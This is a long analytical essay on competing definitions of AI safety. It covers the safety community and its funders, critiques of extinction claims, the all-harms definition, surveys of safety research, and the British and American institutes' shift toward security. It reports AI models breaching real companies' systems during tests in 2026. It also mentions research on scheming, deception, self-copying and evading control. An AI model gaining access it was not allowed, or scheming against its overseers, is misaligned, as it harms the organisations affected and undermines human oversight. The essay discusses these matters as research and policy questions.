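A fairly small community developed the argument and still does much of the work. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues, 2024) studies this community as an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared methods of producing knowledge. The paper finds its foundations in longtermism, in the study of existential risk, and in effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that tries to do as much good as possible with its resources. It examines four activities that sustain the community: web forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, research papers, and prize competitions.

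Ahmed and colleagues open their paper with an imaginary student who joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence*, finds the forums, takes a job building language models and reads safety papers from the same forums in the evenings. By then, one community has influenced the student's reading, career and research. The researchers argue that the community's mixing of moral conviction with claims to knowledge matters more as its members spread through companies, universities and policy organisations, because their ideas now shape public debate.

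The main forums are LessWrong and its more selective offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum. Transformer reports that writers must gain "significant trust" from existing members to join the Alignment Forum, and that working on alignment for a living is not enough. *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft, 2023) lists prizes of $25,000 to $50,000 for the three main grades of winner.

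Open Philanthropy, the foundation that ran the contest, is now called Coefficient Giving. Since January 2024 it has given more than $205 million to groups working on what it calls "navigating transformative AI", according to Transformer, which discloses that the foundation is its main funder. In 2022, much of the new money came from the FTX Future Fund, a charity of the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried. Ahmed and colleagues note that the community carried on after FTX went bankrupt and the fund dissolved. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) says that wealthy technology donors have spent hundreds of millions of dollars over the past decade, and that this created a supply of trained people who found work in AI companies, universities, think tanks and the federal government.

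*A genealogy of AI safety*, a study of the field's funding and publications, found that government money overtook philanthropy around 2023, when several countries set up institutes or funding programmes. Those governments do not necessarily see safety as preventing catastrophe, so some of the change reflects a broader field rather than more money for people who hold that view.

The argument may still be right, but people who share friends, funders and forums can easily make the same mistake. Transformer quotes researchers who raise this worry about studies of "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues goals of its own. They compare these studies with the ape-language research of fifty years ago, when eager scientists read too much into their animals' behaviour. The researchers take the risk of scheming seriously and want better experiments. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation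 Apollo Research, defends the habit of bypassing slow academic review, arguing that three months at the frontier of AI are like three years elsewhere.

Outsiders may also overestimate how much the community agrees. McLean (2024) interviewed 17 safety experts for *Big Picture AI Safety* and found more opposition than expected to the standard view that the main threat is a takeover by misaligned AI. Concern about catastrophe also extends well beyond the forums. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, by the blogger Alexander (2026), cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences, most of them academics with no company ties. Over half put the chance of human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" at 10% or more, and 72% wanted safety research to have a higher priority.

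### Does the evidence meet an engineer's standard?

Survey answers are opinions, and safety engineers normally require stronger evidence. In November 2026, WIRED asked ten experts what the real nightmares of AI were. One of the experts was Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation that often criticises the AI industry. According to the institute's *Press* page, Khlaaf distinguished real safety concerns from unsubstantiated claims about extinction, and pointed to the existing field of risk assessment, which has rigorous standards and methods.

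*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and West, 2025) explains what those standards require. Before a regulator approves a dangerous system, its makers often have to present a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. "Acceptably" should refer to a threshold that society has agreed on. Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who pioneered risk analysis, suggested an upper limit for nuclear power of about one death a year for every 10,000 people, roughly the risk that people accept in everyday life. Khlaaf and West complain that AI companies' frameworks contain claims about models not causing "large-scale catastrophe" without giving a number or defining such a catastrophe. They also object that the companies choose the threshold themselves. Starr thought that in a democracy experts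 should measure a risk and let society decide whether to accept it.

According to Human-IST's summary, *AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on AI and existential risk and found a fragmented debate with "bold yet often unsubstantiated claims". *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, an essay in Noema, argues that the unknowns grow so quickly over time that planning around long-range forecasts is impractical.

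Davila Montenegro shares some of this scepticism and sees no defensible basis for presenting extinction within four years as established science. But researchers can still analyse a risk that has no historical frequency. They can study mechanisms, test components and collect expert judgements, provided that forecasters state their assumptions and which observations would change their forecasts. The abilities that Axios lists are a reasonable start, because developers can test for planning, concealment and resistance to shutdown one at a time. The Anthropic models that broke into real companies' systems during tests in 2026 showed that an AI can gain access it should not have, but not that it could keep control of anything against determined opposition. Most of the steps from a break-in to extinction are still supported by argument rather than evidence.

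Holders of this view can also reply by applying Khlaaf's standard to the companies. Suppose that the chance of extinction is 10%, spread evenly over the next fifty years. Each person's risk is then 0.2% a year, or 20 deaths for every 10,000 people, which is twenty times Starr's limit. To meet the limit, the chance over fifty years would have to be below about 0.5%. Khlaaf could fairly answer that the 10% comes from a poll and that nobody has measured the risk. That doesn't excuse the developers, though, because a regulator would not license a reactor if nobody could work out how likely it was to melt down. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) gives the hypothetical example of Boeing's head of safety announcing before take-off that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe and that Boeing doesn't yet know how to make it safe. Most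 passengers would get off without asking how that chance was calculated.

The objection succeeds against anyone who presents a probability of extinction as a finding. It gives much less support to the idea that developers can ignore the risk until somebody proves it. Khlaaf and West themselves want developers to produce evidence of safety for each critical use, which is stricter than what companies do now. The remaining dispute is whether that evidence has to address extinction.

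### The criticism of the ideology

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile Torres, a philosopher, object to the values behind the view. In *The TESCREAL bundle* (2024), they group seven overlapping movements under an acronym made from their initials: transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Broadly, these movements look forward to technology transforming or surpassing humanity. Gebru and Torres argue that the ambition to build AGI grew out of these ideas, that its roots lie in twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics, and that discriminatory attitudes survive in it. They also argue that talk of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" helps the people building AGI avoid accountability for harm to marginalised groups.

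Longtermism bears most directly on AI safety. If trillions of future people count as much as the living, a tiny reduction in the chance of extinction can outweigh almost any harm to people alive today. Critics fear that powerful people will use this reasoning to excuse such harm. Schneier on Security's *AI Risks* (2023) describes the whole dispute over AI risk as partly a contest over power and the distribution of resources.

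The best reply is that the argument for catastrophic risk doesn't depend on longtermism. A person can reject eugenics, care nothing for people who don't yet exist, and still want to stop a machine from killing the 8 billion people alive now. The history of an idea can explain why certain people noticed it first or pressed it too hard, but it can't show that a system with the wrong goals would accept correction. The criticism is stronger against claims about priority. Someone who wants to spend a hundred times more on preventing extinction than on preventing wrongful arrests or biased lending may well be counting future generations to justify that ratio, and should say so.

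Gebru and Torres also make an engineering objection, separate from their historical one. They argue that engineers can't test AGI for safety the way they test a system with a specific use, because AGI has no defined task, and that researchers should build systems with defined tasks instead. Dobbe reached a similar conclusion from system safety. Some people who hold the catastrophe view have come to a similar position. For example, the contributor to the Imagining the Digital Future Center wants an international ban on developing more powerful AI systems.

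## Safety as preventing every kind of harm

On the all-harms view, research on biased lending and research on human extinction both belong to AI safety, because both aim to prevent harm from AI. People can hold this view without thinking the two harms are equally bad. They object to using the definition of AI safety to decide in advance which harm the field should work on.

### The definition and the case for it

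The philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini make the fullest case for the view. They count a research project as AI safety if, and only if, it is "aimed at preventing or reducing harms from AI systems' development and deployment". Because the definition includes development, it covers harm to the workers who process training data and environmental damage from training, as well as any harm the finished system does. It also covers the fraudster's email, bias, privacy violations and the use of artists' work as training data without their consent.

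Many safety researchers would probably agree with this definition, but Harding and Kirk-Giannini complain that the field doesn't follow it. They distinguish the "manifest" concept, which people believe they are using, from the "operative" concept, which determines how they actually apply a word. For example, a university department might sincerely say that it hires the best candidates, but in practice consider only graduates of three famous universities.

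As evidence, Harding and Kirk-Giannini point to researchers who use "AI safety" and "AGI safety" interchangeably, to a 2021 research agenda that emphasized "long-term and long-tail risks", and to the AI Alignment Forum, whose main stated reason for existing is the danger of powerful misaligned AI. Most of this is what people write about the field, which is only indirect evidence of how they apply the term. A count of the projects that safety funders turn down would be better evidence. The separate "ethics" and "safety" teams at AI companies, which Harding and Kirk-Giannini want merged, are closer to direct evidence of the operative concept.

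They then ask which concept of AI safety would be best to have. In their view, a good one should explain why the field's typical projects belong together, and using it should help reduce harm from AI.

Defining AI safety as the prevention of harm from AI includes work that narrower definitions would leave out. A philosopher who asks whether intelligent machines would seek power has little in common with an engineer who builds a detector for unusual inputs, except that both are trying to prevent such harm. A definition limited to future catastrophes would exclude much of the engineer's work, while one limited to engineering would exclude the philosopher and people who propose licences for the developers of the largest models. Harding and Kirk-Giannini add that harms of very different sizes can have the same cause. Language models produce hate speech and bomb-making instructions because their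 training text contained both. This is a good reason for researchers to read each other's work, but a weaker reason to think they form a single field, since few people would put sewer engineers and surgeons in one discipline even though both prevent illness.

To show that their concept would reduce harm, Harding and Kirk-Giannini imagine three research communities. The first ranks every project by how much harm the project is expected to prevent. The other two rank projects the same way, but one considers only future catastrophes and the other considers only projects that use engineering methods. They argue that the unrestricted community would prevent the most harm. If that community can judge all projects equally well, it must do at least as well as the others, because the best project on a long list is at least as good as the best project on part of that list. But real funders make mistakes,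 and a specialist who compares two similar proposals may make fewer than a generalist who compares a lending audit with a theory of machine goals.

Their more practical argument is about gatekeeping. Suppose two teams run the same experiments on today's models, and only one adds that the results will help to control future systems. A field restricted to future catastrophes would accept that team's paper and reject the other, although the experiments are equally good. Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out that mostly researchers who already hold the catastrophe view add such a sentence. The objection seems right, but their own definition has a milder form of the same problem because it also depends on what a project is "aimed at". A company could describe almost any attempt to make its product more reliable as an effort to reduce harm.

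Some people worry that a broad definition would take attention away from catastrophe. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that work on preventing catastrophe would lose only its automatic priority. If it prevents more harm than other work, a community that ranks projects by merit will still put it first. They suspect that it doesn't prevent more harm, but offer no estimate. Someone who thinks extinction is likely could therefore accept their definition and still disagree with them about which work to fund.

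### What even this definition leaves out

This definition is broad, but Harding and Kirk-Giannini list research on AI that falls outside it, such as work on justice for people whom an AI system has already harmed. Deciding what the Dutch government owes the families it wrongly accused of benefits fraud doesn't prevent the harm they suffered, although the prospect of paying compensation might make the next government more careful.

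Questions of power and legitimacy don't fit well either. If a city let a private company's algorithm run its housing waiting list without consulting anyone, residents could reasonably dispute who has the right to decide, even if the algorithm made fewer mistakes than the officials had. Some people also value transparency for its own sake. Software that shows a rejected borrower what would have changed the bank's decision helps that person understand and perhaps challenge it, whether or not the bank ever improves its model. The definition also leaves out work on human flourishing, such as research into new forms of political representation, because that work aims to make life better and not just less harmful.

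Harding and Kirk-Giannini also observe that safety research usually assumes that some outcome is harmful and that researchers can measure it. Work that challenges either assumption often falls outside the field. For example, an argument about whether fairness can be measured may not count as AI safety, even though a project that uses a disputed measure of fairness to improve lending does. ETO similarly excluded philosophical debate about what fairness is.

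A project can belong to several fields at once, so these exclusions needn't stop anyone from doing the work. But they give some AI ethics researchers a reason to be wary of joining. Someone who thinks the police should not have face recognition at all, however accurate it is, gains little from a field in which researchers would begin by counting the people the technology harms.

### What safety researchers publish

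*AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) reviews mainly peer-reviewed papers to find out what AI safety covers. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh did the review because they were uneasy about how closely people had come to associate the field with human extinction. They thought this could exclude researchers who care about safety for other reasons, mislead the public, and make people who doubt the extinction argument resist safety measures in general.

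Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched Web of Science and Scopus, two large indexes of academic publications, up to 1 November 2023. A paper matched if its title, abstract or keywords contained a term for AI, a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", and a word for a stage of a system's life, such as "design", "train" or "delete". The search found 2,666 papers. They added 117 more by following citations from 11 influential papers, including some that had not been peer reviewed. They then removed papers that were not mainly about AI, gave no clear safety motivation or applied only to one narrow area. This left 383 papers, about 14% of the total.

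They sorted these papers by the kind of risk addressed. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, such as wrong training labels that make image classifiers perform badly. The second largest dealt with a lack of monitoring and included work on interpretability. The third dealt with systems whose purpose the designers had misunderstood or misstated. The smallest of the eight groups, "undesirable behaviour", included theoretical work on machines that rewrite themselves or tamper with their own rewards, as well as the few papers that directly discuss extinction. Most of the research was practical, and the most common type of work was developing and testing algorithms.

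The review is good evidence that peer-reviewed safety research is not mostly about extinction. It is weaker evidence for the all-harms view, because making a classifier cope with bad labels is a typical concern of the behaves-as-intended view. The search terms, which included "robust" but not "fair", "bias" or "privacy", also influenced the result. A paper on discrimination appeared only if it also used the vocabulary of safety. Even so, the review found research on privacy violations and on making models forget personal data, and the largest cluster of terms in the papers concerned people and society, including trust and accountability.

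Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that their review left out most preprints and all the discussion on LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum. It therefore probably understates the share of work on catastrophe. Their search also ended before the field's most recent growth. They want research on existential risk to continue, but within a "pluralistic" conception of AI safety that treats extinction as one concern among many and extends the work engineers have long done to make aircraft and medicines safe.

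### The International AI Safety Report

Governments have also used the term broadly. After the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England, they commissioned a regular scientific report on advanced AI. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who helped develop modern machine learning, chairs the report. More than 100 experts contributed to the second edition, including nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations.

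*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides the risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Systemic risks come from the widespread use of AI across society and need not involve an attack or a fault. The previous edition, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), used the same three categories but included more risks in them.

| Category | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
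|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | Fake content that harms individuals; manipulation of public opinion; cyberattacks; biological and chemical attacks | AI-generated content and crime; influence and manipulation; cyberattacks; biological and chemical risks |
| Malfunctions | Unreliability; bias; loss of control | Unreliability; loss of control |
| Systemic risks | Jobs; the global divide in AI research; market concentration; the environment; privacy; copyright | Jobs; human autonomy |

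Even the shorter list goes well beyond accidents and catastrophes. Under human autonomy, for example, Bengio and colleagues discuss early evidence that relying on AI tools can weaken critical thinking, and that a small share of people who use AI companions show signs of increased loneliness. A companion app can have this effect even when it works as its makers intended.

The report's glossary defines the safety of an AI system as its "being unlikely to cause harm, whether through malicious misuse or system malfunctions". Taken literally, this is narrower than the report's list because it excludes systemic risks, which make up a third of the report's scheme. The wording may just be loose, but the stated concept is narrower than the one in use, which reverses the pattern that Harding and Kirk-Giannini describe.

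Bengio and colleagues explain that they narrowed the 2026 edition to "emerging risks", which arise at the frontier of what AI can do and where the science is least certain. They wanted to complement a new United Nations body with a wider remit, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Bengio also co-chairs the panel, so this looks like a division of labour rather than a decision that bias and privacy no longer matter. The panel's *Preliminary Report*, published in July 2026, covers human rights, democracy, child safety and human flourishing, as well as the uses of AI in health and education. Its subtitle refers to the "opportunities, risks and impacts" of AI. A reader who wants an official account of bias now has to look in a publication without "safety" in its title. Harding and Kirk-Giannini hoped to end this kind of separation.

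### Concept creep

Fearnley and Habli explain the growing scope of "safety" with "concept creep", a term the psychologist Nick Haslam used in 2016 for the way words about harm gradually expand in meaning. In the 1970s, for example, researchers used "bullying" for deliberate, repeated aggression by a child against a less powerful one. The word spread horizontally to new kinds of behaviour, such as shunning a colleague or abusing someone online. It also spread vertically to milder behaviour, including acts that were unintentional or happened only once.

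Fearnley and Habli argue that "safety" has spread beyond its meaning in safety science, which concerns unacceptable risks of injury and damage. The term has spread horizontally, to other kinds of harm such as injustice and extinction. A British government paper for the 2023 summit, for instance, listed bias and disruption to the labour market among the harms to consider when assessing whether AI is safe. The term has also spread vertically, to less severe harms to health. Safety engineers have long counted severe psychological injuries such as trauma, but AI researchers now also propose testing whether a chatbot damages its users' emotional wellbeing or exposes them to offensive language.

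They think the technology itself caused much of this expansion. Chatbots and recommendation systems adapt to each user and reach millions of people, so they can do kinds of harm that older machines couldn't. For example, months of conversation with a chatbot might harm a lonely person, a risk that engineers of nuclear power stations had no reason to study.

The account works better for injustice and wellbeing than for extinction. Concern about extinction is new to safety science, but within AI safety it came before most of the work on everyday failures. Extinction would also involve death, which has always been central to safety science. The new element is the lack of past cases to study.

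Fearnley and Habli don't claim that the expansion is good or bad overall. One benefit they see is that a broader assessment can reveal how harms interact. If a company reads its users' conversations to catch fraudsters, it reduces misuse but harms privacy, which an assessment of misuse alone will miss. They also expect better safety cases, because when "safe" could refer to many harms, developers have to specify which ones they mean, who might suffer them and why the remaining risk is acceptable.

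The problems with such a broad definition include quarrels within the field and an impossible workload. After the 2023 summit, the Oxford philosopher John Tasioulas complained that its declaration had stretched safety to cover "pretty much all values under the sun". Fearnley and Habli also warn of "safetywashing", in which developers present general improvements in a model as progress on safety. For example, more capable models tend to give fewer wrong answers, and some wrong answers are harmful, so a company with a loose enough definition could describe nearly every new model as a safety advance. Harding and Kirk-Giannini have the opposite fear, that a narrow focus on future catastrophe lets companies talk about safety while resisting rules for the products they sell now. Companies could do either, so the danger of safetywashing is a poor reason to prefer one definition to the other.

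### Can a definition this wide guide funding or law?

A foundation with $1 million to spend on AI safety might receive two proposals that each cost that much. One would stop a bank's software from wrongly refusing 2,000 loans. The other would supposedly lower the chance of human extinction by one in a million, which would save 8,000 of the 8 billion people alive today in expectation. But nobody can measure such a small change in probability, and if the true figure is one in a billion, the expected number falls to eight. The foundation would also have to decide how many wrongly refused loans are as bad as one death. Both proposals are eligible if AI safety means preventing every kind of harm, but that definition doesn't include a way to choose between them.

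Defenders of the broad view can reply that the definition of a field doesn't usually rank its projects. Medicine includes treating both acne and cancer, but that doesn't determine how much funding each should get. A funder who considers only catastrophes is also making a judgement about the bank's customers, without having read their proposal.

This is a good reply, but health economists can compare treatments by the years of healthy life they add, an imperfect but usable measure. No similar measure covers a refused loan, a leaked medical record and the loss of human control. Without one, ranking projects on their merits largely means trusting whoever ranks them, and a panel of alignment researchers will probably rank them differently from a panel of fairness researchers. Harding and Kirk-Giannini want political discussions of AI safety to include experts on social harms as well as catastrophes,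 and the same advice would make sense for funders.

Funders can also specialise without giving up the broad definition, just as a cancer charity can accept that acne is a medical problem. A foundation that wants to prevent loss of control over AI can say so in its call for proposals, which would answer much of the complaint that a broad term dilutes the field. It becomes a problem when a fund says it supports "AI safety" in general but rejects all but one kind of work.

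This broad definition of safety is harder to use in law, because people need to know in advance what the law forbids. Fearnley and Habli quote the journalist Reed Albergotti, who asked readers to imagine that the US agency that protects workers from physical harm also had to prevent discrimination and keep laid-off workers employed. Such an agency would need several kinds of expertise and would have no obvious way to choose among its duties.

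The European Union's AI Act shows how hard it can be to define harm in law. Fearnley and Habli quote a draft of Article 5 that would ban certain manipulative AI systems if they are likely to cause "physical or psychological harm", and they note that the Act doesn't define psychological harm. The final Act refers to "significant harm" instead, which leaves courts to decide what is significant. Trauma would presumably qualify, though it is much less clear whether a few months of increased loneliness would. A broad reading would protect more people but make it harder for the makers of a companion app to tell whether their product is legal. Experts and lawmakers can also use the same term differently. Bengio and colleagues include job losses among "systemic risks", and they warn readers that the AI Act uses the phrase for the risk of large-scale harm from general-purpose models.

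Harding and Kirk-Giannini could fairly answer that they are defining a field of research, not drafting a statute. Lawmakers can write one rule for discrimination in lending and another for manipulative chatbots, each with its own threshold and regulator, while researchers study both under one name. Fearnley and Habli worry that if everything becomes a safety issue, the concept will be "operationally meaningless". That danger is real when someone uses the word alone as a standard, as in a contract that requires only that an AI system be "safe". The parties could fix such a contract by naming the harms, the people at risk and the level of risk they will accept, and the requirement would then be just as clear without the word "safe".

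## Safety as national security, and governments that reject the word

Governments found the definition of AI safety too broad as soon as they began testing AI models, because testers need to know which harms to look for. In November 2023 the British government included a long list of harms under safety, from biased answers to the loss of human control. By the middle of 2025 Britain and the United States had both shortened their lists and renamed the offices that did the testing. The British government now prefers to talk about security, and the US vice president began his first major policy speech by saying he was not there to talk about safety.

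### Bletchley Park and the first institutes

Britain held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed on *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which the UK government published. They described fairness, accountability, privacy and the reduction of bias as "critically important", which helps explain Tasioulas's complaint about how much the declaration covered. The complaint is only partly fair, because that passage lists safety as one item alongside fairness and ethics, and the signatories used the phrase "safety risks" mostly for the most capable general-purpose models. They feared that these models could cause catastrophic harm through deliberate misuse or "unintended issues of control", especially in cybersecurity and biotechnology. People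 worried about discrimination or extinction, and officials responsible for stopping cyberattacks, could all find their concerns in the text, which probably helped so many governments agree on it.

Britain also launched its AI Safety Institute that month, and the United States announced one of its own. According to the UK government, the British institute would explore "all the risks", from bias and misinformation to the unlikely but extreme case of humanity losing control of AI completely. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) set out four areas for its first tests:

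- whether a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack, make a biological or chemical weapon, or spread disinformation on a large scale
- effects on society, including biased outputs, discrimination, loss of privacy and psychological harm
- how well a model's safeguards stand up to people who try to break them
- abilities that could lead to loss of control, such as deceiving human operators or making copies of itself

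The plan also said, "Both AI safety and security are in scope." The institute had no power to regulate companies or block a release, and it would not certify any system as safe.

One of the government's reasons for doing this work itself was that only governments can test for dangers to national security, because the tests require very sensitive knowledge. A university can't easily check whether a chatbot's advice on nerve agents is correct. This reason applies well to weapons and cyberattacks but hardly at all to bias, which university researchers had been measuring for years without secret knowledge. So from the beginning, the argument for a state institute supported its security work more than its other work.

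### Vance in Paris

The French government called the next big meeting, in February 2025, the AI Action Summit. President Macron's AI envoy, Anne Bouverot, promised a tone that was "neither catastrophising, nor naive", as Fortune (2025) reported, and Macron's office promised "massive" investments. US Vice President JD Vance began his speech there by saying, "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety," and added that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", according to Shivaram (2025) of the American broadcaster NPR.

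Vance's main argument was about growth. *Vance rails against 'excessive' regulation at Paris AI summit* (Adamson and Madhani, 2025) quotes him comparing AI to the steam engine and warning that the new industrial revolution would never happen "if overregulation deters innovators from taking the risks necessary". He also argued that governments were using safety to control speech. In *Transcript of JD Vance remarks at Paris AI Summit* (lmmx, 2025), a lightly edited version of the speech posted online, he distinguishes between protecting a child from an online predator and preventing an adult from reading an opinion that a government considers misinformation. His example of ideology in AI was an image generator that had depicted George Washington as Black. He was also suspicious of large companies that ask for safety regulation, since the rules might protect them from competitors.

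The R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* makes a fuller case for the speech. R Street, an American think tank that favours free markets, thought the earlier summits were pessimistic and gave a platform to groups that wanted to slow or pause AI. It also argued that if heavy rules hold back Western companies, authoritarian governments will supply the technology instead, and free speech, privacy and civil rights will suffer.

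The argument about speech has some merit. An institute that tests models for misinformation or bias has to decide what counts as either, and people in a democracy have good reasons not to want a government office to decide that. Testing whether a model can break into a computer doesn't raise this problem. But Vance's example came from a private company's product, and the British institute could not have ordered a company to change its product. The argument about growth is much stronger against the EU's AI Act, which imposes legal duties, than against an institute that isn't a regulator. The British government had expected its institute to help the industry, because people and businesses would adopt AI more readily if it was safer.

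Vance objected to the word "safety" and to some of the policies it had come to stand for, but he kept the parts of AI safety that concern foreign enemies. In the same speech he promised to protect American AI and chips from theft and misuse, and to stop hostile governments from using AI to threaten Americans. He also said that not all concerns about safety would "go out the window".

More than 60 countries, including China, signed the summit's declaration in favour of AI that is "ethical, safe, secure, and trustworthy", but the United States and Britain did not. Adamson and Madhani quote a spokesman for the British prime minister, who said that the text didn't deal sufficiently with national security and that the decision was "not about the U.S." Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called the summit a "missed opportunity" to address the risks of AI and the economic changes it would bring.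 Britain renamed its institute three days after Vance's speech.

### Two new names

Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, announced at a security conference in Munich on 14 February 2025 that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute, keeping the initials AISI. The new name was meant to reflect a "focus on serious AI risks with security implications", such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, according to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*. The institute gained a team to study criminal misuse together with the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing. It would no longer "focus on bias or freedom of speech".

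The government maintained that little else had changed. Kyle said that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said that it had focused on security "from the start". Ten days later, in *AI Security Institute*, Kyle (2025) told Parliament that the new name better described the priorities the team had "always" had. That is hard to reconcile with the 2023 plan, which included biased outputs and systemic discrimination in one of its four areas. Perhaps the plan promised more work on bias than the staff ever did. Kyle added that his department dealt with bias in other programmes, such as the Fairness Innovation Challenge, a competition. He also cited the International AI Safety Report's warning that danger might come from "the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them, and said that the institute would be critical to dealing with that danger.

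The United States went further in June 2025, when Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* quotes his reason: "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". Yet the new centre's tests are largely about national security. It would concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It would also be the industry's main point of contact in the government, compare American models with those of rival countries, search foreign models for backdoors (hidden ways of controlling a system), and oppose "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by other governments.

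| Area of work | UK institute after the change | US centre after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons | Kept | Kept |
| Bias, discrimination and individual rights | Left to other parts of the department | Absent from the announced tasks |
| Loss of control | Kept | Absent from the announced tasks |
| New work | Crime, including fraud and child sexual abuse images | Rival countries' models, support for industry, opposition to foreign regulation |

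An office limited to "demonstrable" risks had an easy reason to leave out the catastrophe view's concern about loss of control, because in 2025 the case for that concern still rested mostly on argument. Researchers could already demonstrate that a model helped with hacking by giving it a computer to hack. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) nevertheless predicted that the centre would keep evaluating the safety of systems while paying more attention to their commercial potential.

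Journalists still use the older word, "safety". In August 2026 the Trump administration settled the details of voluntary tests of how well the most advanced American models can hack. A few days earlier, Anthropic and OpenAI had disclosed that their systems had breached other companies. The tests were about cybersecurity, but Reuters headlined its story *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026). The White House had still not published the framework in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), so outsiders could not easily judge how much else the tests covered.

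### The case for security, and what it leaves out

The best case for the change, which doesn't depend on Vance's complaints about censorship, is that a state institute should do the work that nobody else can. It has a few hundred staff at most and can't study every harm that AI might do. Governments have classified knowledge of weapons, intelligence agencies that watch foreign hackers, and the authority to share what they learn with allies. The British institute works with the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's technical authority on cybersecurity, and with the Ministry of Defence's laboratory. A charity or university studying bias would gain much less from such partners.

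Framing AI safety as security also makes it easier to defend when governments change. Politicians who dislike regulation and suspect that "safety" means policing speech will still fund protection against biological weapons. MacKenzie quotes a reaction to the American renaming that welcomed the survival of the institute's "core mission" as a sign of bipartisan support (*Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation). The Trump administration could have closed the office, which its predecessor had created, but it kept the office inside the same standards agency and gave it more to do.

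However, a government that treats AI safety as national security has reason to look for threats from enemies and criminals, but much less reason to examine itself. A national security institute would probably never have tested the software used by the Dutch officials who wrongly accused families of benefits fraud. AI Now (2025) saw the British institute's partnership with the defence laboratory as a sign that the government was turning its attention to using advanced AI in defence, and objected that such systems bring their own dangers, including weaknesses that attackers can exploit. An institute that works closely with the defence ministry may find it awkward to report that the ministry's AI is unsafe.

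Moving work on bias to another team also has a drawback. The institute tests some models before public release, so it can find faults while developers still have time to correct them. Researchers elsewhere in the department would need the same access to catch discrimination that early.

### Did the research change?

Carvao (2025), writing at Harvard's Kennedy School, thought that the American renaming marked a real change of priorities, from long-term risk and public accountability to "innovation, speed, and global competitiveness above all". One could argue that Britain, by contrast, changed only its institute's name and left the research alone. The British institute publishes a good deal, so readers can check whether its research has changed.

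In December 2025, ten months after the change, AISI still described itself as "dedicated to AI safety and security research". By then it had tested more than 30 advanced models. The UK government's factsheet on the results, *AI Security Institute* (2025), lists tests of cyber security and of help with biology and chemistry, but also of autonomous behaviour and influence over people.

The list of research areas on the institute's website shows the continuity better. Only two of AISI's seven examples, cyber misuse and safeguards, are mainly about people who set out to do harm. Alignment researchers ask "How reliably do AI systems behave as intended", which is almost exactly how someone with the behaves-as-intended view would put it. Control researchers look for ways to supervise a system even if its goals are somewhat wrong. Autonomy researchers test whether AI systems can copy themselves,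 manipulate people or evade attempts to control them, which is close to the "loss of control" area of the 2023 plan. The other two areas are AI's influence on people's views and how to make society more resilient as AI spreads.

Its posts from 2026 follow the same pattern. In June AISI released RealityTest, which tests whether AI systems admit to being AI when a user asks, in text and speech and in five languages. The tests are not about weapons. In May it published research on whether AI systems will become harder to oversee, and agreed to work more closely with Australia's institute, which still has "Safety" in its name. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from December, says that alignment "is not solved" and describes oversight as increasingly critical for "AI safety".

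So in Britain the renaming changed the institute's label more than its research, except on bias. But an institute that works with intelligence agencies won't publish everything, so its public output probably understates its security work. A name can also influence later hiring and funding decisions, even if it changes nothing at first. Ministers do use the new vocabulary. In April 2026 Liz Kendall, Kyle's successor, proposed working with "middle powers" such as France, Germany and Canada on AI security, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). Kendall said other countries had become interested after the institute showed that Anthropic's Claude Mythos could exploit security weaknesses.

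Carvao's reading fits the American case better, because the Commerce Department gave its centre new duties, such as resisting foreign regulation, that have little to do with preventing harm. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (October 2026) mentions a partner called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. This appears to be the American centre under another new name, which also omits "safety".

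### Accidents and attackers

Engineers distinguished safety from security long before ministers took an interest in the words. Lin and colleagues, who define AI safety by unintended harm and AI security by deliberate attack, explain the distinction with a message sent over an unreliable line. Suppose a bank sends an instruction to pay £482. It adds up the digits, gets 14, and attaches the last digit, 4, as a check. If noise turns 482 into 432, the digits add up to 9, which doesn't match the 4, so the receiver stops the payment. The check is useless against a thief, who can change the amount to £982, work out that the new check digit is 9, and send both. To stop the thief, the bank needs a code that depends on a secret key as well as on the message.

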